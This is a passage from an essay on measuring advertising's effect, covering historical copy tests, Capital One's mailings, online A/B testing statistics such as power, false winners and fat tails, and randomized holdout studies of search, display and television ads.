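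Starch tried to measure how much reading an ad led people to buy. Between 1944 and 1946 his interviewers asked readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* which ads they had read and what they had bought in the ten days after the issue appeared. Pilibosian reports that, typically, about 330 of every 1,000 readers of an issue read the average large ad for a frequently bought product such as soap or cigarettes, and 42 of those 330 bought the product within the ten days. Starch estimated that 24 of the 42 would have bought it anyway, that seven had read the ad because they already used the product, and that two had other reasons both to read the ad and to buy. He attributed the remaining nine purchases, about a fifth of the total, to the ad.

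This was a serious attempt to measure incremental effect without an experiment, and the large subtraction was a step in the right direction. Its weak point is the 24, which Starch got by assuming that readers of the ad would otherwise have bought at the same rate as non-readers. He then had to estimate separately how the two groups differed, and any difference he missed would be credited to the ad. He also found that ad styles became less effective over time. One type of toilet-soap ad brought in 9.3 buyers per dollar early on but only four later, a decline of the kind Bauer's argument would predict.

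Makers of goods sold in shops could also test advertising directly by comparing towns. Hopkins tried new products in four or five towns and watched whether people who used the free sample went on to buy. Each trial cost $3,000 to $5,000, most of which came back in sales. But towns differ in their shops, competitors and weather, and five towns make a small sample. Trials of broadcast ads usually lasted three to six months, which researchers universally thought far too short, according to the trade magazine *Sponsor* (1951).

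Most brand advertising was hard to test one ad at a time. *Matching Media and Messages to Markets and Motivations* explains that a single ad for a national brand leaves such a faint impression that field studies normally measured whole campaigns. When the Newspaper Advertising Bureau tried to detect the effect of single ads in 1968, it needed matched home-delivery routes in six cities. Split-cable television, which from the 1970s showed different commercials to matched households and tracked what they bought, was too slow and expensive for most tests of individual ads.

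### Direct mail and the credit card

Direct mail gives an advertiser more freedom to test than a newspaper does. The sender decides who gets which version, can divide the mailing list at random, and can compare as many versions as the list allows. Hopkins describes a magazine publisher who, before mailing five million letters, might try 25 different ones on 1,000 people each and use the one that paid best. Hopkins mentions postage of one or two cents, so the 25,000 trial letters would have cost $250 to $500 to send.

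A thousand people per letter were probably too few. Suppose 2% of people reply and all 25 letters are equally good. Each should draw 20 replies, but the luckiest of the 25 will draw about 29 by chance, and the publisher will think he has found a letter 45% better than the rest. A second mailing of the winner would expose the mistake. Hopkins believed that averages established on a small scale "always hold". That is true of a plan chosen before the test and tried on enough people, but not of a winner picked from many after the results are in.

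Advertisers can test offers as well as wording. According to Ogilvy, Shell tested 35 premiums, found that steak knives did best, and then tested different knife designs. Credit-card companies took this furthest, because their product is little more than a set of terms. By Capital One's own account, most cards once had the same credit limit, interest rate and annual fee, and its founders set out to use data and scientific testing to match offers to people. A card issuer can change the rate, the fee, the envelope and the list of recipients. It also sees who applies, how much they borrow and whether they repay, so it can work out what a reply is worth.

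*Fast Company* magazine reported that Capital One ran 28,000 experiments in 1998. Jim Manzi, who founded a company that makes software for business experiments, later wrote that the number was reportedly above 60,000 a year by 2000. Capital One had 11.7 million customers at the end of 1997, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. The firm's growth shows that testing was good business, but not that its letters had become much more persuasive. Many of the tests concerned prices and the choice of borrowers, and a customer who takes a card because it charges less is responding to a better offer.

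The cases above give a rough estimate of search capacity in each period. The costs are in dollars of the time, and $1,000 in 1923 would be nearly $20,000 now. The last row assumes 10,000 letters per test at 50 cents each.

| Method | Versions or tests a year for one large advertiser | Wait for results | Cost of one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed ads, 1920s | Dozens to a few hundred | Weeks, or two to three months for a monthly magazine | The advertising space, partly repaid by sales |
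| Test towns, 1920s | About 10 | Up to about three months | $1,000 to $5,000 |
| Trial letters, 1920s | 25 or more per mailing | Weeks | $10 to $20 in postage per version |
| Split runs in one weekly paper, 1950s | At most about 100 versions, in pairs | Weeks | The advertising space |
| Credit-card mailings, around 2000 | 28,000 to 60,000 tests | Weeks for replies, months or years for repayment | About $5,000 |

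The figure for test towns comes from Hopkins's work for a food company, for which he tried more than fifty plans in five years. He found small improvements every so often, and at the end of the five years he found a plan that cut the cost of selling by 75% compared with the best earlier plan. If results like that were common, effects would have a fat tail and the extra tests of later decades would have been worth a great deal. But Hopkins gives only this one case, and he does not say how many other clients tested for five years without a similar result.

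## Online A/B tests and the size of the gains they find

Each of Capital One's tests used thousands of letters. A website's visitors arrive on their own, and showing half of them a different page costs almost nothing, so online firms can run far more tests. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year. In 2018, thirteen organizations together tested roughly that many variants. But Optimizely, a company that sells testing software, reports that the median company runs 34 tests a year and only 3% run more than 500.

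### Thousands of tests at once

If each of Microsoft's tests lasted two weeks, nearly 4,000 would be running at any moment. Even a company with many products can run that many only by putting the same people into many tests at once.

The software takes something that identifies the visitor, such as an account number or a browser cookie, adds the name of the test, and scrambles the two into a number that is effectively random. An even number might mean the old page and an odd number the new one. The same inputs always give the same number, so returning visitors see the same version, as is usual according to the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*. Each test has a different name, so it divides visitors afresh. If one test changes the buttons and another changes the order of search results, about half of the people with new buttons get the new order, and so do about half of the people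 with old buttons. The new order raises or lowers sales in both groups alike, so the comparison between the buttons stays fair.

Analysing parallel tests separately can give misleading results when two changes affect each other, for instance if one test turns the background blue and another turns the text blue. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) describes an early debate over this problem. Some engineers wanted designs that measure every combination of changes, but the industry chose to run tests in parallel and analyse each one by itself. The tests in the study from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, lasted 11 days on average and included about 19 million users each. Tests usually run for whole weeks because people behave differently on different days of the week.

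Random assignment can still go wrong, so testing software counts the people in each group, and engineers distrust a result if the counts are further from the planned split than chance would plausibly explain. The Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, once tested a donation box with rounded corners and measured a 15% drop. The staff found an effect that large implausible and asked an outside statistician, who noticed that the groups were unbalanced. A bug had caused the share of data from one version to drift between 50% and 100% during the test.

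How many people a test needs follows from a short calculation. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measure from one user to the next, and n the number of users in each group. Luck alone gives the difference between the two group averages a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the customary 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a true effect of size δ to clear that bar 80% of the time, δ must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in all. Solving δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which testers round up:

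n = 16σ²/δ²

For a click, which either happens or doesn't, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the click-through rate. If 7.19% of a page's visitors click and the firm wants to detect a 2% lift, σ² is 0.0719 × 0.9281, or about 0.0667, and δ is 2% of 0.0719, or about 0.00144. The formula gives roughly 516,000 users per variant. A 10% lift would need only about 21,000, because the number of users needed falls with the square of the effect. Detecting a lift half as large therefore takes four times the traffic, and few sites have that much.

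### Small gains and false winners

Several of Kohavi's co-authors have helped run tests at large companies and have reviewed thousands of them. In their experience, gains are typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. They report that gains at Bing are rarely above 0.3%. At Airbnb, 250 tests of search results over a year and a half raised conversion by 6% in total, and the average successful test added 0.3%. These figures imply that about 20 of the tests succeeded and the other 230 ideas did not measurably help.

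*What Can Be Learned From 1,001 A/B Tests?* (Georgiev, 2022) gives a similar picture. It covers tests that users of a statistics platform ran, and Kohavi and colleagues cite a median lift of 0.1% and a mean of 2.1% from it. Because the mean is about 20 times the median, a small number of tests must have reported very large lifts, some of them probably by luck. Lifts in published tests are more inflated. Georgiev's earlier *Analysis of 115 A/B Tests* covers tests that a design website had put online, and their mean lift was 12.3%. After he removed 30 tests with lopsided groups or signs that somebody had stopped them at a lucky moment, the mean fell to 3.8%.

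These gains look tiny beside those from Hopkins's headlines, which he said could multiply returns five or ten times. The comparison is not quite fair, because Hopkins was comparing whole ads, and newspaper readers had no reason to look at any of them. A visitor to Airbnb already wants a room, and a new page has to beat one that has survived hundreds of earlier tests. In *A/B Testing Paradox*, a commentary on 74 tests with an average lift of 0.15%, Nielsen (2024) also argues that the better a site becomes, the less the next test adds. The testing in that case still had a return of 620%, because a very small percentage of a large business is a lot of money.

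When most ideas do nothing, many apparent winners are flukes. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really work. With 80% power, it detects 80 of the 100. At the 5% significance level, 2.5% of the 900 that don't work will look significantly better by luck, and another 2.5% will look significantly worse. That gives about 22 false winners, or 22% of all the firm's winners. If π is the share of ideas that do nothing, the false share of winners is 0.025π ÷ (0.025π + power × (1 − π)). Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, applied this formula to success rates that companies have published. The companies count successes in different ways and cannot know the true rates, so the results are rough.

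| Where | Share of ideas that succeed | False share of winners at 80% power | False share of winners at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

An independent estimate is close to these. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* examined 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform and estimated that about 70% of the effects were truly zero and that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false positives.

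Stopping a test as soon as the result looks good makes matters worse. The measured difference fluctuates while a test runs, so someone who checks it every morning and stops on a good day will often stop at a peak. Georgiev calculates that a nominal p-value of 0.025, reached after five looks, is really about 0.08. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the change does nothing.) *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) found that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence, and estimated that this raised the share of false discoveries among such tests from 33% to 40%.

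The largest reported gains come from very small tests. In December 2021 a website that collects case studies reported that a new landing page had raised conversions by 337%. Three of 82 visitors to the old page had converted, against 12 of 75 visitors to the new one. The p-value was 0.009, but a firm would need about 41,600 visitors per page to detect a 10% lift at that conversion rate. With about 80 per page, the test had about a 3% chance of detecting one. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer calculate that a statistically significant result from so weak a test is a false positive 63% of the time, even at a company where a third of ideas succeed.

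### The rounded buttons

The same problem appeared in a leading academic journal. In 2023 Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that rounded shapes on web pages attract more clicks than square ones. Their main evidence was a test on a start-up's website, which counted clicks on a "Contact Us" button. With square shapes, 32 of 445 visits led to a click (7.19%), compared with 53 of 474 (11.18%) with rounded shapes, a lift of 55% (p = 0.037).

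The lift amounts to about 19 more clicks than the square version's rate would have produced. The 95% confidence interval, the range of lifts reasonably consistent with the data, ran from 3% to 147%. The test had 3% power to detect a lift of 2%, which is about what experienced testers would have planned for. The journal article also included an advertising study that divergent delivery on Google Ads had spoiled, and two laboratory studies of 104 and 65 people that showed lifts of 46% and 108%.

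Kohavi and colleagues repeated the test on the much larger websites of SeaWorld Orlando, an American theme park, and two Norwegian retail chains, Obs and Obs-BYGG. They set the length of each test in advance, at 42 days for SeaWorld and 112 for the retail chains.

| Test | Users or visits | Click rate, square | Click rate, rounded | Lift | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original start-up site | 919 | 7.19% | 11.18% | 55% | 0.037 |
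| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million | 47.13% | 47.21% | 0.16% | 0.20 |
| Obs-BYGG | 2.25 million | 5.43% | 5.45% | 0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs | 1.95 million | 10.07% | 10.14% | 0.73% | 0.09 |

Pooling the three gives a lift of 0.21% with a p-value of 0.08, so the true effect may be zero and is very unlikely to be as much as 1%. Two tests from a Dutch-run database of web experiments, with about 167,000 users each, found lifts of 0.68% and 0.07%.

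These were not exact repeats of the original study. SeaWorld changed all its buttons and counted clicks on any of them, while the shops changed only the one that adds a product to the basket. An exact repeat is impossible because the start-up's site no longer exists. Shape may matter more on an unfamiliar site, where visitors have little else to go on, but it would have to matter about 260 times as much to explain the original result. Kohavi and colleagues polled 87 experienced testers before the results came in. The median guess was 0.1%, and the highest was 8.2%.

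Seven million users are too few to show whether rounding buttons helps a little. By the formula, detecting a 0.21% lift would take about 4 million users per variant at SeaWorld. At Obs-BYGG, where far fewer visitors click, it would take about 63 million, more than ten times the population of Norway. Many effects of this size must go undetected, and a firm loses very little by choosing button shapes by taste.

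Luck probably inflated the start-up's result, as it could inflate the best of the magazine publisher's 25 trial letters. If an idea's true lift equals one standard error, it counts as a significant win only when its measured lift exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about double the true lift. Significant results from weaker tests exaggerate more. If rounding really added 2%, a significant result from a test as small as the start-up's would overstate the lift by a factor of about 28 on average, and if it added 0.21%, by a factor of more than 200.

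Large firms have the same problem when they add up their successes. *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, shows that adding up the measured lifts of a firm's launched features overstates their true total, and that the excess disappears only as statistical power approaches 100%. If Airbnb's 6% is a sum of this kind, the real gain was somewhat smaller. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a newsletter post for marketers, describes a conversation that its author has encountered in some form at every company's testing team. The team has run 100 experiments and launched 23 changes with a combined lift of 28%, and an executive asks why the site's conversion rate is slightly lower than last year. The team blames the market and may be right, but the 28% was probably mostly luck. The usual remedy is to repeat a surprising test before believing the result. According to Kohavi, Airbnb's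 search team set its significance threshold at 1% and reran any test with a p-value between 1% and 10%.

### Fat tails and the value of more ideas

Whether 100,000 tests are worth much more than 1,000 depends on how often a test finds a very large improvement. The best-known case is from Bing, where an employee suggested in 2012 that the search engine change how it displayed ad headlines. According to Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests*, the change needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but managers gave it low priority and it waited for months. When someone tested it, it raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year.

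Azevedo and colleagues measured how unusual such cases are, using 1,466 Bing tests of search ranking and page design. The outcome was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. Most results were close to zero, and the middle half fell within a band only 0.036 percentage points wide. The best was 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations above the mean. If the results had followed a bell curve, the best of 1,466 would be a little over three standard deviations above the mean.

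They described the extreme effects with a power law, in which the chance that an idea's effect exceeds x is proportional to x^−α, so a smaller α means a fatter tail. Their 2018 draft put α at 1.15 for Bing's main measure. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) used a later estimate of about 1.31. At that value, effects twice as large are only about two and a half times as rare. According to the final version of the work, as quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's past gains. The 2019 article also cites evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay.

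By the same estimates, a typical idea at Bing has a true effect of around 0.003%, while a test on 20 million users has a standard error of about 0.022%, seven times as large. A small positive result is therefore almost certainly luck, and the firm should assume the true effect is close to zero. A very large result is probably real, because a few ideas do have big effects and luck seldom produces a result that large.

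How much a wider search helps depends on the tail of the distribution of effects. For a bell curve, the expected best of n ideas grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n). For a power law, where the share of ideas with an effect above x is x^−α, the best of n ideas is typically about as large as the effect that one idea in n exceeds. Setting x^−α equal to 1/n gives x = n^(1/α). The table assumes perfect measurement, and its last three columns are relative to the best of 10 ideas.

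| Ideas tested | Best idea, bell curve (standard deviations above the mean) | Bell curve, relative | Power law, α = 3 | Power law, α = 1.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 34 |

If the gains from ideas follow a bell curve, a firm that has tested 100 ideas improves its best one by only 29% by testing 900 more. It would do better to find ideas that are better on average, or to measure the ones it has more carefully. If the gains instead have a fat tail with α = 1.31, the extra 900 ideas make the best one almost six times as good, so the capacity to test many ideas matters much more.

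A firm has a limited number of users, so testing more ideas leaves fewer users for each. Azevedo and colleagues worked out when testing more ideas is worthwhile. A test with n users can reliably detect only effects above some multiple of σ/√n. Under a power law with tail exponent α, the total value of all effects larger than a threshold d is proportional to d^−(α − 1), so the value a test finds grows as n^((α − 1)/2). At an α of 1.31, doubling the users in a test adds only about 11% to the value it finds, while testing twice as many ideas on the same total number of users raises the total value found by about 80%. If α is above 3, small tests find almost nothing, and the firm should give all its users to a few promising ideas. The published version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), recommends the "lean" strategy of many smaller tests when the tail is very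 fat. It estimates that testing 20% more ideas on the same number of users would raise Bing's gains by 17.05%, and the formula above also gives about 17%. The estimate assumes that the additional ideas are as good as the ones Bing already tests.

The fat-tail estimate calls for caution because it depends heavily on a few dozen extreme results, and faulty experiments produce extreme results too. The team removed every test that showed signs of trouble, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. A power law also can't continue for ever. At an α of 1.31, the best of a million ideas would be about 6,600 times as good as the best of 10, but no search engine can satisfy more than 100% of searches. The tail was much thinner for the two measures of long-run Bing use, with α at 4.0 and 3.8. Engineers considered these measures more important, but they are so hard to move that the estimates are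 uncertain.

### Better pages or stronger persuasion

An online test shows that a change raised a metric, but not why. In many cases the change made the site more useful. Bing's main measure was whether people found what they were looking for. Airbnb's search tests raised bookings largely by changing which rooms people saw, and a guest who books because the right room came up first has received better service. Firms also test page speed and customer support.

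The individual results that Kohavi and colleagues cite are mixed in this respect. One retailer gave its search bar a higher contrast and measured 5.6% more sales in a test on about 900,000 visits, presumably because more people noticed the bar. In five tests that added or removed an Apple Pay button, which saves customers from typing in their card details, the average effect was 6.1%, though only one of the five was a clear win. Adding a line next to the purchase button about what makes the product special is closer to Hopkins's work. It won in 39% of 23 tests, with an average effect of 6.8%, though even this line may work by telling shoppers something they wanted to know. Both averages come from a commercial database of test results, which, like most such collections, probably overstates the effects.

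Bing's 12% revenue gain is just as hard to interpret. The change made ad headlines longer, which may tell searchers more about what they will find or may just make the ads harder to overlook. Bing earns money from clicks either way, and the revenue figure does not show whether advertisers sold more. A gain from conspicuous ads may also fade as people learn to ignore them, and a two-week test is too short to detect that.

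To tell whether a change served customers or only persuaded them, a firm would have to follow them after the purchase and compare returns, complaints, cancellations and repeat orders between the two groups. A change that persuades people to buy things they don't want should raise sales at first and returns later. Outcomes like returns are rarer than clicks and take longer to appear, so the sample-size formula calls for even more users. Bing's average test had 19 million people, and its engineers still based most of their decisions on short-run measures.

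## Randomized tests of whether advertising raises sales

A/B tests usually compare one version of a page or an ad with another, as split runs did. To find out whether an ad raises sales at all, an advertiser has to compare it with no ad. That comparison matters most for a firm with shops, a website and a familiar name, since many of its customers would have bought anyway.

### Who sees an ad

Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't can make the ad look more effective than it is. People who shop online a lot also see more ads, because they spend more time online and ad platforms look for the users who seem most likely to buy. Suppose a shop could reach a million people, of whom 100,000 are keen shoppers. This month, 5% of the keen shoppers and 0.5% of the others will buy. The shop runs an ad that has no effect, and the platform shows it to 80% of the keen shoppers and 10% of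 the others. Then 2.6% of the people who saw the ad buy, against 0.6% of those who didn't, so the ad seems to have quadrupled people's chance of buying.

A holdout test, which withholds the ad from a random control group, avoids this, because the control group and the test group contain about the same share of keen shoppers. But only some of the test group will come across the ad, and keen shoppers will again be over-represented among them, so comparing them with the entire control group would bring the bias back. The simplest solution is to compare the two groups as wholes and then scale up:

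effect on the people reached = (test group average − control group average) ÷ share of the test group reached

In the example, the ad reaches 17% of the test group. If the whole test group buys 0.017 percentage points more often than the control group, the ad raised buying by 0.1 percentage points among the people it reached. This comparison is fair but imprecise, because the 83% who never saw the ad add noise. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) describes a more precise method that Google uses. When a user in either group is due to see an ad, the software simulates the auction for the space with the tested ad among the bidders and records whether that ad would have won. Analysts then compare only the users in each group for whom it would have won.

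When someone typed "ebay shoes" into a search engine, the online marketplace eBay paid for a link at the top of the page, just above a free link to the same site. In 2012 it stopped buying such ads on Microsoft's MSN but kept buying them on Google. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) report, in the supplement to *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, that clicks from MSN to eBay were then 5.6% lower. Because shopping varies with the season, they used clicks from Google to estimate how much clicks from MSN would have changed anyway. This comparison reduced the estimated loss to only about half a percent, because nearly everyone who would have clicked the ad clicked the free link instead.

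That comparison was clear but not randomized. For searches that did not mention eBay, such as "used guitar", the company switched off its Google ads for 60 days in randomly chosen regions that accounted for about 30% of its American traffic. Sales there barely changed, and eBay's estimated loss on the ads was 63 cents per dollar spent. Conventional analysis of eBay's own data had suggested returns of more than 1,000%. The ads increased purchases by people who had never or seldom bought on eBay, perhaps because they learned that eBay sold what they wanted. But most of the money was spent on clicks by regular customers, who bought just as much without the ads.

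Some advertisers already allow for this. Grenfell, who writes about online advertising, says that every search advertiser aims for a lower cost per purchase on searches that include the brand's name, because they suspect the ad is far less likely to have caused those purchases. They are right, but it takes an experiment to measure how much less likely.

In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2016) studied 12 American Facebook campaigns with random control groups, covering 435 million observations of users. They set the control groups aside and tried to reproduce the experimental results with methods that advertisers commonly use, such as matching each person who saw the ad with a similar person who didn't. The methods often failed, even with a great deal of information about each user. A later version of the study covered 15 campaigns,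 and in half of them the estimated lift in purchases was wrong by about a factor of three. According to an account quoted on the blog eBiz Facts, a retailer in one of the 15 at first seemed to need 1,490 ad views for each buyer, but the number rose to 14,300 once it subtracted the people who would have bought anyway.

More data have not solved the problem. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) tried again in *Close Enough?*, using 663 Facebook experiments and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. For purchases and similar outcomes, the median lift in the experiments was 5%, while the better of their two statistical methods estimated 24%. Matching can pair people who saw an ad with people of similar age and browsing habits who didn't, but it can't account for what they had already decided to buy. According to *The High Cost Of Bad Measurement*, a column in the trade publication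 AdExchanger, most advertisers still rely on methods that overstate their results.

### Why large tests give vague answers

Randomization removes bias, but sales data are so noisy that even very large experiments can give imprecise estimates of the return on advertising. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 online experiments by large American retailers and brokerages, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers. Yet for the median experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a firm might learn only that its return was between a loss of 40% and a gain of 60%.

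Advertising's effect on sales is hard to measure because most people buy nothing in a given week and a few spend a lot. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of sales was commonly ten times the average. Suppose a retailer's customers spend $7 each on average during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $70. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods. To break even, the ads must raise sales by 28 cents per person, or 4%. By the sample-size formula for online tests, the retailer needs a million people in each group to tell ads that break even from ads that do nothing. With groups that large, the confidence interval for the return is still about 140 percentage points wide. To tell a 10% return from a zero return, the retailer would need 100 million people in each group. The total of 200 million is more than half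 the population of the United States.

The same arithmetic explains why comparisons without random assignment are so misleading. In this example, a break-even ad accounts for about four millionths of the variation in spending between people, so if keen shoppers are even slightly more likely to see the ad, that difference will far outweigh the ad's effect.

It also limits how well advertisers can optimize. A firm that wanted to choose the most profitable of ten ads would need ten groups of this size, so most firms choose by a measure that ads affect more easily, such as clicks. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, by Lewis, Rao and Reiley, describes clicks as the leading example of the new measures that online advertising has made common. A firm can therefore compare an enormous number of ads and still know very little about which ones earn money.

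### Television, from split cable to 288 brands

Before the internet, television advertisers ran randomized tests on split cable. *How T.V. Advertising Works* (Lodish et al., 1995) combined 389 tests from one such system, BehaviorScan. Some compared two commercials, and others, called weight tests, compared different amounts of advertising.

According to Johnson and colleagues, 115 of 292 weight tests (39%) showed a significant rise in sales, but the threshold was so lenient that ads with no effect would pass it 20% of the time. Luck alone would have produced about 58 such results, so up to half of the apparent successes may be flukes. Each test had at most about 3,000 households. Knowledge at Wharton's *How and When Advertising Works* reports Lodish's finding that ads that worked raised sales by 18% on average. That figure is probably too high, for the same reason that the measured lifts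 of winning web pages are. Among 42 campaigns that seemed to work, the extra sales in the two years after the campaign were about as large as those during it. For established products as a whole, the average advertising elasticity was 0.05.

*An Update of Real-World TV Advertising Tests*, by Hu, Hayati and colleagues, extended the series of tests to May 2008. The later tests suggested that heavier television advertising had become more effective for established products since the mid-1990s. The BehaviorScan test towns are no longer in use.

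The largest recent study of television, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, had no random control group. It used store sales and local television advertising for 288 brands of packaged goods, such as soft drinks. Since last week's commercials may still affect this week's shopping, the researchers first built a stock of advertising for each local television market, in which older ads count for less:

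A(t) = a(t) + δ·a(t − 1) + δ²·a(t − 2) + …, going back 52 weeks

Here a(t) is the advertising in week t and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the effect that survives from one week to the next. They then estimated how sales (Q) move with that stock, allowing for prices and for competitors' advertising:

log Q = β·log(1 + A) + price effects + adjustments for store, season and month

The coefficient β is roughly the advertising elasticity, including sales in later weeks.

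The adjustments serve as a substitute for random assignment. They account for a brand selling better in some stores, in some seasons and in months when it is popular across the country, all of which advertisers can predict and target. The remaining variation in advertising is between local markets and between weeks, and much of it comes from how television stations sell time. Advertisers buy as much as 80% of that time well in advance. For the rest, they take the slots that are available, sometimes including ones they hardly wanted because a seller has bundled them with others. One city may therefore see more cola commercials than another in a given week for reasons unrelated to demand for cola.

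The method assumes that advertisers don't target short-lived surges in local demand. If they do, the estimates are too high, and if they instead advertise more where sales are unexpectedly weak, the estimates are too low. As a check, the researchers compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, where shoppers should be much alike but see different amounts of advertising.

The average elasticity was 0.023 and the median 0.014, and two thirds of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Earlier reviews of published estimates had found averages above 0.15. A brand with sales of $500 million that keeps 30 cents of each dollar and spends $25 million on commercials would pay $2.5 million to advertise 10% more. At an elasticity of 0.15, the extra advertising would bring in $2.25 million of margin and nearly cover its cost, but at 0.023 it would bring in only about $350,000.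 Shapiro and colleagues calculated that for more than 80% of the brands, a little more advertising in a given week would have lost money. Only about a third of the brands earned more with their actual schedules than they would have with no advertising.

*How Often Does Advertising Really Pay Off*, a reply in AdExchanger, pointed out that at least 11.2% of the brands had a clearly positive long-term return. It added that advertising might also let a brand charge higher prices, which the study did not examine. The point about prices is fair, because a brand that can charge 2% more without losing customers gains more than most of these campaigns earned.

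### Display ads and the visitors they bring

The most encouraging large body of evidence for advertisers comes from Google's display ads, the banners and pictures on other companies' websites. Johnson and colleagues analysed 432 holdout experiments from summer 2015, which covered 431 advertisers and averaged 4 million users each. The software assigned 70% of users to the test group and 30% to the control group. Each advertiser chose what to count as a conversion, including purchases, sign-ups and searches for the nearest store.

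| Outcome | Experiments | Median lift | Range from 10th to 90th percentile | Significantly positive | Expected by luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits | 347 | 16.6% | −1% to over 200% | 195 | 9 |
| Conversions | 184 | 8.1% | −9% to 83% | 53 | 5 |

The ads therefore had some effect, beyond reasonable doubt, but most of the conversion experiments were too small to detect one individually. The results may also overstate the effect of a typical campaign, because the advertisers had volunteered for an experimental service that Google offered only to clients with medium or large budgets, and firms that test their ads may run better campaigns than others. Counting browsers instead of people hides part of the effect, because someone who sees an ad on a phone and buys on a laptop counts as two users.

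People who came to a site because of an ad converted little more than half as often as other visitors, so a 10% rise in visits typically brought a rise in conversions of only 5% to 7%. An advertiser who assumed that visits and sales rose equally would spend too much. The effects also mostly ended when the ads did. Among 89 campaigns that the researchers could follow for four weeks afterwards, the median campaign gained no further visitors. In about a third of them, the test group later visited less often than the control group, which suggests that some of the visits the ads prompted would have happened later anyway.

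### Brand and direct-response advertising

Some marketers think that results like these leave out the kind of advertising that works. They accept that the evidence is weak for brand advertising, which tries to make a name familiar and liked. But direct-response advertising, such as junk mail or an online ad with an order button, asks the reader to act at once. Its practitioners have tested it for a century and say it clearly raises revenue. Sceptics reply that the Google experiments followed users through to conversions on the advertisers' own sites, and the effects were still small.

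Neither side has the evidence it needs, because the Google experiments mixed direct-response campaigns with brand-building ones. Johnson and colleagues say that any lift in visits or conversions was incidental to the brand-building campaigns, and that Google did not tell them which ones those were. The 8% median lift in conversions could therefore reflect a mix of strong direct-response campaigns and weak brand campaigns. An 8% lift is also not obviously small, since many businesses would be happy with 8% more orders if the ads were cheap enough.

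Most of the marketers' successful tests had a different weakness, the lack of a group that saw no ad. This gap matters little for a mail-order firm with no shops, but a great deal for a well-known online seller. eBay's search ads were direct-response advertising, with every click and purchase recorded, and they looked hugely profitable until the company switched them off.

A fair test would include every campaign in a large set that owners had labelled as direct-response before launch, whether or not the owners cared about measurement. It would hold out a random group from each campaign, count purchases by person, and follow people for a few months to catch returns and purchases that the ads had only brought forward. It would also include unknown sellers. Their relative lifts will be huge, since almost nobody buys from them without seeing an ad, so extra profit per dollar spent is a better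 measure. To show what optimization adds, each test would need three groups, which would see no ad, the seller's first attempt, or the winner of many rounds of testing. If the winner earns much more extra profit than the first attempt, the marketers are right about the power of testing. Similar profits would mean that testing has mostly found better ways of reaching people who were going to buy anyway.

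### Small effects over many exposures

An ad's effect can be negligible per person and still be large in total. Suppose one user in 1,000 would convert without an ad. A lift of 8% then adds one conversion for every 12,500 people. In a Google experiment of average size, with 2.8 million people in the test group, that would be about 220 extra conversions. The campaign would be very profitable if each conversion were a mortgage, but it would lose money if each were a tube of toothpaste.

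According to a World Bank blog post on Lewis and Rao's work, American advertising revenue was $173 billion a year, or about $500 per person. Adding up the measured effects of individual campaigns could overstate the total influence of this spending, because rival ads partly cancel each other out. If Shapiro and colleagues' average elasticity held over large changes, a brand that halved its television advertising would lose about 1.6% of its sales, but it might lose much less if its rivals also halved theirs.

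The sum could also be too small. Each holdout test withholds one campaign for a few weeks from people who still see all other advertising, including other ads from the same firm and its competitors. People in the control group may have known the brand since childhood, partly because of earlier advertising. Such a test measures what one more campaign adds, but can't show whether decades of advertising have made people want more things, or different ones.

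Removing a whole category of ads comes closer to measuring the total effect of advertising in that category. In an experiment with about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for six weeks before the 2020 American presidential election. They found no detectable effect on what people knew, whom they favoured or whether they voted. Voters in a presidential race have usually made up their minds, and the participants still saw political ads elsewhere, so the result is weak evidence about ads for ordinary products such as toothpaste. A commercial version would remove all ads for a product such as soft drinks and count how many people bought.

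An individual ad can also have a large effect even when the average effect is small. One in ten of the conversion experiments at Google showed a lift of more than 83%. Chance inflated some of those results, and some came from advertisers who had few customers to begin with. The advertisers would have to rerun the campaigns with new control groups to find out how many of the lifts were real.
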